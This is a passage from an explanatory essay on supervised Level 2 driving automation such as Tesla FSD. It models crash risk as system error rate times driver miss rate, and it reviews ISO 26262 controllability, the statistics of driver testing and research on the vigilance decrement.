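# The supervising driver as the safety fallback in Level 2 driving automation

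## What Level 2 automation leaves to the driver

Level 2 driving automation, or partial driving automation, steers a car and controls its speed under the supervision of a human driver, who must watch the road at all times and correct the system's mistakes. Many Level 2 products do little more than keep the car in its lane and maintain a following distance on the highway. Since 2024, however, Tesla has sold one that uses a single large neural network to drive whole routes, including city streets, and other carmakers are following. Tesla claims only that the network and driver are safe together, because an attentive driver catches the network's errors.

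### The SAE levels

The level numbers come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. The definitions are based on the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, accelerating and braking, as well as noticing objects and events and responding to them.

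A Level 2 system steers and controls speed. The driver does everything else, which includes deciding whether to use the system, supervising it, and taking over the whole driving task as soon as necessary, "with or without warning" in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it. The term comes from the J3016 role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures within its operating domain, as EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains, so nobody has to stand by. Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, work this way.

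A car's automation level records how the manufacturer intends to divide roles between the driver and the system, not how well the car drives. Tesla relies on this point in the dossier it published to win European approval, named after the EU provision under which it sought exemptions. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the level as "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility". A Level 2 car doesn't become a Level 3 car because it has gone for weeks without an error or because the driver has stopped looking.

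### How an end-to-end policy drives, and how it fails

For two decades most developers of automated cars built modular pipelines. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how these work. One module combines sensor data with a map to locate the car, another detects and classifies objects, a third predicts where other road users will go over the following seconds, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers build and tune each module separately. When the car does something wrong, they can inspect the data passed between modules to find out, for example, whether the system failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but chose a bad path.

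An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor input into driving actions or a path, without separately hand-written driving rules. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of code with one network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict what competent human drivers did in recorded situations. It then drives naturally in ordinary situations but performs poorly in rare ones, because the recordings contain few examples of them. In the second phase, engineers collect or simulate rare cases and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer human interventions.

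A learned driving policy is attractive because real traffic produces more odd situations than anyone can write rules for, but its errors are hard to list in advance. What the policy does in a given scene depends on what it learned from more or less similar scenes, so there are no written rules to check for gaps, and every software update can shift the weak spots. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a chapter of the owner's manual, gives ten examples of situations that may need the driver, including unprotected turns across fast traffic, debris and construction zones. According to the chapter, these are "only a fraction" of the possible situations, and the car can suddenly swerve when conditions appear normal, so even a driver who has memorized the list has to watch everywhere.

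Many of these errors are also *silent failures*, meaning that the car gives no warning and the driver has to notice the error unaided. The car can warn the driver only if some component detects the problem, as it can with a blocked camera. But a network outputs a path through a red light the same way it outputs a good path, so there is no warning unless a separate check flags the path. Modular cars have silent failures too, since an undetected pedestrian triggers no warning in either design. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to Mercedes-Benz, adds a separate check. Its design runs a conventional rule-based system alongside the end-to-end policy and switches to the rule-based system when an evaluator measures low confidence. That should help with low-confidence errors, but would presumably do little about high-confidence ones.

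### A trip with FSD (Supervised)

Tesla has two Level 2 products. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and maintains its speed, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), drives the whole route. Tesla's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is detailed enough to reconstruct a trip in a Model Y fairly exactly.

The driver enables the feature while the car is in park, checks that the cameras are clean and enters a destination. If the doors are shut and the driver's seat belt is on, the driver can start the trip by holding a button on the touchscreen and briefly pressing the brake. The car shifts into drive or reverse and pulls out of the parking space. It turns at intersections, drives through roundabouts, stops at traffic lights and changes lanes without requiring confirmation. If another car backs out of a driveway and stops halfway across the lane, FSD slows and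 steers around it where there is room. At the destination, it parks if it detects a suitable space.

The driver's hands and feet may be idle, but the driver must still pay attention. Tesla tells drivers never to assume that the car will stop at an intersection or continue through it, and makes them responsible for deciding which is right. In effect, the driver makes every decision in parallel, compares it with what the car is doing, and steps in when the two differ. The comparison is hard because a car that is about to brake late looks, for a while, the same as one that is not going to brake at all. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the news site Electrek, describes a recent case in which, by the driver's account, a Tesla running version 14.3.7 of the software did not stop for an active railroad crossing and came close to hitting a train.

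To intervene, the driver presses the brake, presses a scroll button on the steering wheel, or steers. Any of these ends the automation and gives the driver the whole task at once. The turn signal may not cancel a lane change that is already under way, so the driver has to use the wheel. Tesla recommends practising these interventions somewhere without other traffic. When the car cannot steer, it sounds a chime and displays a message, and the driver must take the wheel immediately. FSD also disengages after *automatic emergency braking* (AEB) activates. AEB is a separate function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision.

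The touchscreen shows the surroundings and the car's planned path. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that such displays let a supervisor anticipate the car's actions instead of reacting to surprises. That seems right for a planned turn but is less clear for errors, because a display of what the system has detected cannot show an object it has missed.

A *driver monitoring system* (DMS) uses sensors and software to infer, throughout the trip, whether the driver is attentive. In current Teslas, it relies mainly on a cabin camera and responds to inattention with escalating warnings. Edmunds, the car-review site, quotes a version of the Model Y manual that describes FSD as a "hands-on feature" and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Earlier versions of the software required periodic steering input, TechSpot reports, but the camera now checks attention instead. In the current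 Model Y manual, Tesla asks for a slight turn of the wheel only when the camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms.

### Highway systems and the other makers

Ford's BlueCruise is also a Level 2 system, but much narrower in scope. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined its first version in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, with lane centering. In hands-required mode, the driver must hold the wheel, and the system works on any road with suitable lanes and visible markings, at up to 113 mph. In hands-free mode, the driver may let go but must keep watching the road, and the system works only on pre-mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, at up to 80 mph. BlueCruise does not turn at intersections or handle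 traffic lights. The driver therefore supervises fewer kinds of maneuver than an FSD driver does, though at speeds where a mistake can cause serious harm.

Engineers deliberately built some of BlueCruise's limits into the system. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have only ever registered as stationary, because Ford wanted to avoid braking for signs and overpasses. The owner's manual does not mention this rule, though one sentence would have been enough, so drivers found it as hard to foresee as a gap in a neural network's training. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode struck stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking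 systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

Tesla will not remain the only maker of supervised end-to-end driving. In March 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez expected Rivian and Mercedes-Benz, which is using NVIDIA's software, to introduce it that year. They thought Volkswagen might follow through its joint venture with Rivian. InsideEVs had already published a test drive of the Mercedes system, as the company's answer to FSD, when it ran Nedelea's article on Tesla's newest release. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* covers version 15, which began reaching early-access users in November 2026. Tesla advertises a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but, as Nedelea points out, has not disclosed the starting figure.

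FSD launched in the Netherlands in April 2026 and in four more European countries by mid-June, according to EVwire. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after German objections that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The name remains unchanged in the United States. Tesla has promised customers an unsupervised version for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*), but until it arrives, the driver is the fallback.

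### Responsible is not the same as able

The safety argument is that the network and a watchful driver together crash less often than a human driving alone. The network drives well nearly all the time, does not get tired, and has cameras facing in every direction. It occasionally makes a dangerous mistake, but a monitoring system keeps the driver watching, and the driver corrects the mistake before anyone gets hurt. Tesla argues in *Article 39* that safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" for this reason, and cites lower crash rates with FSD engaged.

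The argument tends to confuse the claim that the driver is responsible for the errors with the claim that the driver can catch them.

Responsibility depends on roles, so manufacturers, regulators and courts can settle it by deciding who holds it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online explainer of J3016, says that if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving. The driver's responsibility is not quite as final as the manuals suggest. In 2025, a Miami jury found Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

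A driver's ability to correct an error depends on the driver and the error, and assigning someone the role of supervisor does not create that ability. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a Tesla marketing video in which a 93-year-old woman makes road trips with FSD. She has the same duty to supervise as a 30-year-old driver, but that duty does not ensure that she could stop the car from running a red light. Brian White, a trial lawyer who sues over car crashes, told Osmonbekov that the slow reactions or poor vision that draw people to the system make them "a poor backup for the software". Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are enthusiastic about the technology, also say that safety depends on both the policy and the supervisor's ability to monitor and intervene, which varies considerably between groups of drivers.

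A driver who expects to take the blame has a reason to watch, and Tesla describes its driver monitoring system (DMS) as a way of enforcing the driver's role. But having a reason to watch does not make a driver able to stay alert through an uneventful hour or react in the short time a sudden swerve allows.

Regulators have not always separated the driver's responsibility for supervising the system from the ability to do so. When the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD after more than a year and a half of testing, it explained that the driver remains responsible and that using the system "correctly" makes a positive contribution to road safety. Correct use includes catching the system's errors. Within a week, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, responded. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) requests evidence on how hands-off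 driving affects reaction times, how well the monitoring works, and how RDW assessed the risk that drivers come to over-rely on the system over weeks and months. These questions all concern the driver's ability to supervise, as does part of an investigation by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The investigation, opened in 2025, covers Teslas that ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic with FSD engaged, and NHTSA is examining whether the drivers had any prior warning or adequate time to respond.

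Tesla's dossier reports that in the company's European test cars, over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as a glance at a mirror or side window, before the car crossed a lane line. But these cars came from Tesla's engineering fleet, not from customers, and the lane changes were routine. The figure also does not measure how many of the drivers would have stopped a lane change that was about to go wrong.

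## The safety argument written as a calculation

Tesla's claim that the network and driver are safe together amounts to a multiplication. Count only the errors that would cause a crash if nobody corrected them. Then:

*crash rate from system errors = error rate × miss rate*

The error rate is the number of such errors per mile. The miss rate is the share of them that the driver does not correct in time, and the catch rate is the rest, so a driver who catches 99 errors in 100 has a catch rate of 99% and a miss rate of 1%. The product of the error rate and the miss rate is small if either rate is small enough. A car that almost never made such errors would be safe even with a sleeping driver, and a mediocre car would be safe if its driver corrected every error in time.

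System errors are not the only source of crashes, and the driver is not the only safeguard. A fuller version is:

*total crash rate = error rate × miss rate × (1 − AEB share) + crashes that others cause + crashes that interventions cause*

The AEB share is the fraction of the driver's misses in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) still prevents the crash. It may be small for the errors that matter, because AEB can also miss an object that the driving system fails to detect. AEB did not prevent either of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024.

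Crashes that others cause, such as a truck running into the back of a car at a red light, happen no matter how well the driver supervises. The last term covers crashes the driver causes by intervening unnecessarily, such as braking hard and getting hit from behind, or grabbing the wheel during a correct turn and steering into the next lane. It is linked to the miss rate, because a driver who steps in at the slightest doubt will miss fewer errors but interrupt more good maneuvers.

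### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the system makes one error per 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if uncorrected, and that the goal is one crash per 5 million miles. (Tesla publishes a similar figure, about 5.1 million miles per major collision off the highway with FSD engaged.) Over 5 million miles the system makes 500 such errors. To meet the goal, the driver can miss only one of them and must therefore catch 99.8%.

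If AEB prevents half of the crashes that the driver's misses would otherwise cause, the share the driver has to catch falls from 99.8% to 99.6%. If other road users cause half of the crashes that the goal allows, it rises from 99.8% to 99.9%. With both adjustments, it stays at 99.8%.

Now suppose that engineers make the system ten times better, so that it makes one such error per 100,000 miles, but drivers relax and their miss rate rises from 0.2% to 4%. Over 5 million miles, the system makes 50 errors and the driver misses two of them. The crash rate has doubled to one per 2.5 million miles, although the driver still catches 96% of the errors.

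In the first case drivers correct 499 errors over 5 million miles, and in the second they correct 48. The intervention count falls slightly more than tenfold while crashes double, so a manufacturer that tracked only interventions would not notice the increase in crashes. The 25-fold improvement that Tesla advertises for version 15 of FSD also counts only critical interventions. It could well reflect a much better network, but it cannot show how the miss rate changed, because an error that nobody corrects does not produce an intervention.

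### When a better system makes the car safer

If system errors become *k* times rarer, the new crash rate from those errors is the old error rate divided by *k*, times the new miss rate. This is lower than before only if the miss rate has risen by a factor of less than *k*. In the example, *k* was 10 and the miss rate rose 20-fold. If it had risen tenfold, to 2%, the driver's relaxation would have cancelled the whole improvement and left the crash rate unchanged.

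The same condition holds for small, gradual improvements. Suppose the miss rate is proportional to the miles between errors raised to some power *a*. Multiplying the miles between errors by *k* then multiplies the crash rate by *k* to the power *a* − 1. Improvement lowers the crash rate if *a* is below 1, leaves it unchanged if *a* equals 1, and raises it if *a* is above 1. The example corresponds to an *a* of about 1.3. There is evidence that attention falls as reliability rises, but the argument depends on how steeply it falls, and an *a* of 0.3 would leave most of the benefit intact.

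The driver's miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so from 0.2% it can rise at most 500-fold. A system that made errors less than 1/500 as often as the original would therefore be safer even with nobody watching. The table gives the miss rate that keeps crashes from system errors at one per 5 million miles, and how often a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a system error.

| Miles between errors | Miss rate that keeps crashes constant | One driver meets an error about every |
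|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 2% | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 83 years |
| 5,000,000 | 100% | 417 years |

The middle rows are awkward because drivers must catch most errors but rarely see one. At 100,000 miles between errors, a driver may never see a dangerous error in the life of a car, yet drivers across the fleet must catch 98 of every 100. At a million miles, most drivers will never see one, and four out of five of those who do must react correctly to something they have never seen the car do.

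### Why average rates mislead

The formula is exact if the miss rate describes the driver at the moments when errors happen. It is much easier to measure how often drivers are inattentive over ordinary miles and multiply that average by the average error rate, but the result is right only if errors and inattention are independent.

The original example had 500 errors over 5 million miles and a miss rate that averaged 0.2% across all miles. Suppose half of the errors occur in a tenth of the miles, such as on dark roads late in the evening, where the tired driver would miss 1.1% of errors, against 0.1% everywhere else. The miss rate still averages 0.2% across all miles, but the 250 errors on the dark roads lead to 2.75 crashes and the other 250 lead to 0.25. The total is three crashes, whereas multiplying the averages gives one.

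The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two factors tend to rise together. Darkness could plausibly raise both the system's and the driver's chances of failure, since it makes a stopped car harder for cameras and people to see. It can also hamper AEB, so a second safeguard may fail along with the first. Drivers may also switch the system on because they are tired or want to look at a phone.

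The covariance can also be negative. The network is more likely to make errors in a construction zone, but the zone also looks difficult, so a driver who becomes more alert on seeing the cones will catch errors there at a higher rate than average. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger, so a figure such as the share of time that drivers look at the road cannot simply be used as the catch rate.

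### How engineering standards count the driver

Long before end-to-end driving, carmakers had to estimate how well drivers cope with a malfunctioning car. The usual framework is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a system can malfunction and the driving situations in which that would be dangerous. They then rate each combination for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (how well the driver could cope).

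The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", as quoted in FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European project's taxonomy. Those persons can include passengers and people near the car, but the driver usually matters most. The classes run from C0 ("controllable in general") through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 ("difficult to control or uncontrollable"). Each step from C1 to C3 represents a tenfold difference in probability. By the usual thresholds, at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm in a C1 situation and at least 90% in a C2 situation.

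A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the least demanding) to D. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, C3 leads to ASIL D, C2 to ASIL C and C1 to ASIL B. The more the engineers rely on the driver to control the hazard, the less strict the requirements on the car. Even C1, the best of these classes, allows a miss rate of 1%, five times what the worked example permits.

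The credit also depends on assumptions about the driver. In Part 3 of the standard, ISO (2018) tells assessors to assume that the driver is licensed, fit to drive ("not tired" is its example) and complying with the law, including the duty of care towards others. In the next note, it tells them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as following the car in front too closely. These instructions conflict for Level 2, because a driver who reads messages while the car steers is breaking the rules, and so falls outside the assumption, but this misuse is also highly foreseeable.

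If a design relies on the driver to do something, ISO 26262 requires engineers to specify the action and the controls available for it. They must also validate the assumptions behind the ASIL on the integrated system, and choose the higher class when in doubt. This validation can include testing whether drivers stay attentive, but the requirement doesn't show that a given manufacturer has tested this convincingly.

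A study for the US regulator NHTSA shows how much the safety argument depends on the assumption. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centering system. Aware of reports that drivers were misusing Level 2 systems, they rated Level 2 twice, once for a design that ensures the driver stays engaged and once for a design that does not.

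One of their hazards was that the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane. They rated it ASIL B with an engaged driver and ASIL D with a disengaged driver, the same rating as for Levels 3 to 5. Three of the other four hazards also went from B to D. The fourth, steering too much, was rated D in every case, even at Level 1, where the driver does part of the driving, so assuming an attentive driver did not lower its rating.

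At Level 3 and above, the safety calculation usually gives no credit for the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 at these levels, because the person in the seat may be unable to control the car. The same hardware can therefore have looser safety requirements at Level 2, where the calculation gives credit for a supervising driver who may not be paying attention.

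ISO 26262 also covers only part of the problem. A neural network can plan a path through a red light while every chip and cable works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases by extending the analysis from faults to hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough. Both kinds of hazard look much the same to the driver, so engineers can apply the idea of controllability to both, but the error rates are very different. The ASIL D target for dangerous random hardware failures is below one per 100 million hours. One error per 10,000 miles, at an average of 40 mph, is one per 250 hours, or 400,000 times as often. When faults are as rare as ASIL D requires, a rough estimate of the driver's ability matters little, but in the worked example safety depends almost entirely on the driver.

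Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver. They propose rating driverless cars instead on how reliably they can hand over to their own backup system. Under their proposal, a success rate alone is not enough evidence. Engineers must also state the operating conditions, the kind of fault, the time available, what counts as failure and the number of trials, and must base the rating on the lower end of the confidence interval. They must also compare the capability the car is designed to have with the capability it shows in tests of a given scene, for instance in sun glare or beside a blocked shoulder.

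There seems to be no good reason to treat a human backup more leniently. The claim that "the driver catches 99% of errors" is open to the same objection, because it doesn't specify which errors, on which roads, after how many uneventful hours, or with how many seconds to react.

### The 20-driver test

The best-known method for testing controllability comes from the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary guideline from ACEA, the European carmakers' association. According to the code, advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) do not take over the driving task completely, "thus the responsibility always remains with the driver". *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, links this to the code's heavy emphasis on controllability, because a safety argument that relies on a responsible driver requires that driver to be able to take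 control of a system that may be malfunctioning.

In the test, ordinary drivers without special knowledge of the system face a dangerous situation in a simulator or on a track, and the testers record whether each one copes. Under the code, if all 20 out of 20 drivers cope, this counts as evidence, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of all drivers would cope, which is sufficient for class C2.

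If a share *p* of drivers would cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p* to the power 20, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.86. Twenty successes therefore rule out only values below about 86% at the 95% confidence level. In *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), researchers at BMW calculate that 19 drivers are enough to show 85% if all of them cope. One failure raises the required number to 30, and a second raises it to 40. The researchers also advise against adding ten more people after a disappointing result, because the sample size has to be fixed beforehand.

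The same formula gives the number of drivers needed for higher catch rates, if not one of them fails:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Drivers needed, all successful (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.8% | 1,497 |

Showing the 99.8% catch rate in the worked example would take about 1,500 trials if no driver failed, and about 2,400 if one did. Drivers whose true catch rate was exactly 99.8% would complete the 1,500 trials without a failure only one time in 20. The BMW researchers consider studies with more than 100 participants practically impossible and recommend expert assessment instead, so expert judgment replaces trials when the required catch rate is high.

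A 20-driver test can't distinguish the two cases in the example either. A group of 20 drivers with a miss rate of 0.2% would pass 96% of the time. With a miss rate of 4%, the case with twice as many crashes, the group would still pass 44% of the time. If the true catch rate were 86%, a system with one error per 10,000 miles would crash about once every 72,000 miles.

Even with more participants, a test-track study would still test people who expect something to happen. They meet the error within an hour or two, while the driver in the second row of the earlier table meets it after eight years. To measure the right miss rate, testers would somehow have to present the error to people who had long since stopped expecting one.

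The code also does not require the test. ACEA lists two other routes to the final proof of controllability: a panel of experts from several disciplines, or a direct recommendation from the team that developed the system. The code covers only the period up to the start of production. That made sense when a car's behavior was more or less fixed when it left the factory, but it is a poor fit for a neural network that changes with every software update.

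*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022) added a phase for the years after production starts and questions on updates, misuse and driver monitoring. But it concentrates on Levels 3 and 4 and leaves Level 2 to the 2009 code. The 2009 code therefore applies to a car that drives itself through a city under supervision, and the newer one would apply only if the manufacturer stopped requiring the driver to watch.

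### What defenders can reply

The worked example's error rate is open to objection, because a driver who takes over every 200 miles has not prevented a crash every 200 miles. Many of the shortcomings that Nebot and Berrio Perez report in FSD are annoyances, such as choosing a lane late, driving too slowly, or picking a route that is hard to follow in heavy traffic. Other errors would scrape a wheel, or cause no damage because another driver made room. If errors that would cause a serious crash occur only once per million miles, a catch rate of 80% meets the goal, and most people would find that much easier to believe than 99.8%.

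This is a fair point, and it makes the true error rate the first thing to ask a manufacturer about. But mild errors also inflate the catch rate. They are frequent, often slow, and easy to notice, so a driver can correct hundreds of them without anyone learning how that driver would respond to a sudden swerve. A manufacturer that excludes mild errors from the error rate must also exclude them from the catch rate.

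Defenders can also point out that drivers often intervene early. In the formula, the driver waits for a mistake and then corrects it quickly, but an experienced FSD user may know that the car handles a certain junction badly and take over a block before it, so the error never occurs. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe physical cues that, along with the display, help drivers intervene early. Before the car merges onto a main road, the steering wheel begins to turn and the car creeps forward, so a driver who sees traffic coming can stop it in time.

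Drivers probably prevent many crashes by intervening early, and a laboratory test that surprises the driver with a failure will not measure this benefit. But early intervention works best for errors the driver can anticipate. The remaining errors are abrupt or occur where the car has always behaved well, and drivers are likely to miss a larger share of these than of errors overall. Necessary early takeovers are also hard to identify, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done. A manufacturer can rerun the scene in simulation to find out. If it instead counts every early takeover as a caught error, its catch rate will mostly reflect the easy cases.

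## Staying alert while nothing happens

How reliably a driver catches problems depends partly on how long they have been watching. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals late in a watch. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more double jumps as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews the research on it in partially automated cars and reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task, after which performance levels off.

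Supervising a Level 2 car on a quiet highway resembles Mackworth's task, since the driver watches for a long time, rarely has to act and may get no warning. But a review led by Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and those driving researchers use. Only experiments with drivers can show how much vigilance declines over time in a car.

### Two ways to miss a hazard

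A person can miss a hazard because it looked like everything else, or because it looked a little odd but not odd enough to act on. Signal detection theory separates the two. In this theory, the observer gets noisy evidence about each event and responds when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* measures how well the observer can tell hazards from harmless events, and the *criterion* measures how reluctant the observer is to respond. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of hazards that get a response, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless events that do:

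*sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a driver starts with 93% hits and 7% false alarms, a sensitivity of about 3, and an hour later has 70% hits. If false alarms have also fallen, to 0.7%, sensitivity is still about 3 and the driver has only become more reluctant to respond. If false alarms are still at 7%, sensitivity has dropped to 2.

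A driver who is reluctant to intervene can catch more of the automation's errors by stepping in sooner. A driver who has become worse at telling errors from normal operation can also catch more this way, but only with many more false alarms.

### Why people miss rare hazards more often

Rarity alone is a reason to demand stronger evidence. For an observer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, responding pays only if the evidence favors a hazard by at least this ratio:

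*required ratio = (harmless events ÷ hazards) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

The table applies the formula to an observer with a sensitivity of 3 for whom both mistakes cost the same.

| Share of events that are hazards | Share of hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% |

The observer sees equally well in every row. On the road, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually leads only to a tap on the brake. If a miss counted as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the share in the last row would go back to 7%, so a driver who weighed the consequences correctly would not become reluctant to step in just because the car rarely makes errors. But drivers also learn from experience, and someone who has watched the car handle a thousand junctions has mostly learned that stepping in was unnecessary.

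Because hazards are rare, drivers also go long stretches with nothing to respond to. McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent test hazards can distort experiments, because the hazards themselves may keep drivers alert.

### Forty minutes in a simulator

The psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton have run three simulator studies of the problem. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), 22 people spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself, watching for hazards that the automation would not detect. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. They also described the task as demanding and distressing.

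The 2019 follow-up study tested 60 licensed drivers with an average age of just under 20. The car traveled at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog, passing a vehicle stopped at an intersection every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button when they saw one. Accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the 40-minute session, depending on the condition, according to a summary from Rice University. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group detected only about 88% of the hazards.

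That low starting level is probably due more to the fog than to inattention, because each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second. The decline is more informative, and the significant drop in detections came between the first and second ten minutes, which fits the older laboratory findings. Drivers became more reluctant to respond, but their sensitivity also fell. Some of the reluctance may be an artifact of the practice drive, where hazards were almost twice as common, because drivers may have needed time to adjust, but that would not explain the loss of sensitivity.

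Neither study compared automated driving with manual driving, which is also monotonous. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) made that comparison with the same 40-minute task in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to the summary in *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), both groups detected fewer hazards over time, but only the automated group lost sensitivity. That group's false alarms also rose, whereas they had fallen in the 2019 study. The loss of sensitivity under automation therefore recurs, but the change in willingness to respond seems to vary between experiments.

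Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, used an easier task and found a smaller decline. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute driving video in which an oncoming car passed every two seconds, and had to press the space bar whenever one crossed the centerline, which happened 68 times. The hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of these hazards to 93.8% in the last, and the average reaction time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

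The drop of five percentage points means that the miss rate rose almost fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. The slower reactions matter much less, because a car at 60 mph travels less than eight feet in the extra 86 milliseconds.

### Boredom, exhaustion or a wandering mind

Researchers disagree about why detection declines. According to the underload theory, watching is so dull that arousal falls and attention drifts. According to the overload theory, sustained attention is hard work that uses up some limited mental resource faster than it recovers. The remedy depends on the cause, because an underloaded driver would need more to do and an overloaded driver would need less.

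The 2019 study tested these theories. Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles appeared twice as often or on an unpredictable side of the road, and Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload was the more likely cause. However, the overload theory also predicts a steeper decline over time in the harder conditions, and the decline was not significantly steeper. Inspecting a vehicle every few seconds in fog is also hard from the first minute, so the result may well hold for that task but not for driving on an empty interstate.

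Mishler and Chen tested the theories by giving some participants extra work. One group answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. They detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% for participants who only watched. Another group answered questions about the road scene, such as the current speed limit, and did no better than those who only watched. Mishler and Chen infer that both theories are partly right. They think any question relieves boredom, but a question about the road also occupies the eyes, which the driver needs to spot hazards. However, eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes are a very light load, and reactions still slowed.

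Mind-wandering may connect the two theories, because daydreaming takes up attention that watching requires. It is hard to tell apart from *passive fatigue*, tiredness from having too little to do, because both go with slower responses and more blinking. McWilliams and Ward suggest heart rate as one possible way to separate them, since it tends to rise when the mind wanders but has often been lower in automated driving. The lower heart rate would point to passive fatigue, but they call for more research before anyone relies on this measure.

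Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, doubt that the exhausted "resource" is simply fuel, because the brain's total energy use barely changes between rest and a demanding task. They instead link passive fatigue to a brainstem system that regulates arousal according to a task's drawbacks and rewards. As watching becomes less rewarding, attention shifts to something else. They cite an experiment in which drivers who earned rewards for good manual driving tired later and had fewer accidents. A supervising driver gets no comparable reward, because correctly deciding to do nothing looks the same as not paying attention.

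Automation can also expose tiredness from before the trip. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, participants supervised a self-driving car and drove manually, both without music, and took a five-minute reaction test after each. After supervising, 72% reacted more slowly than after driving manually, and 36% were slower by at least 15 milliseconds, about the average effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The average difference was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments, but the other had just nine participants. The effect would matter most for drivers who switch the system on because they are tired.

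### What happens on real roads

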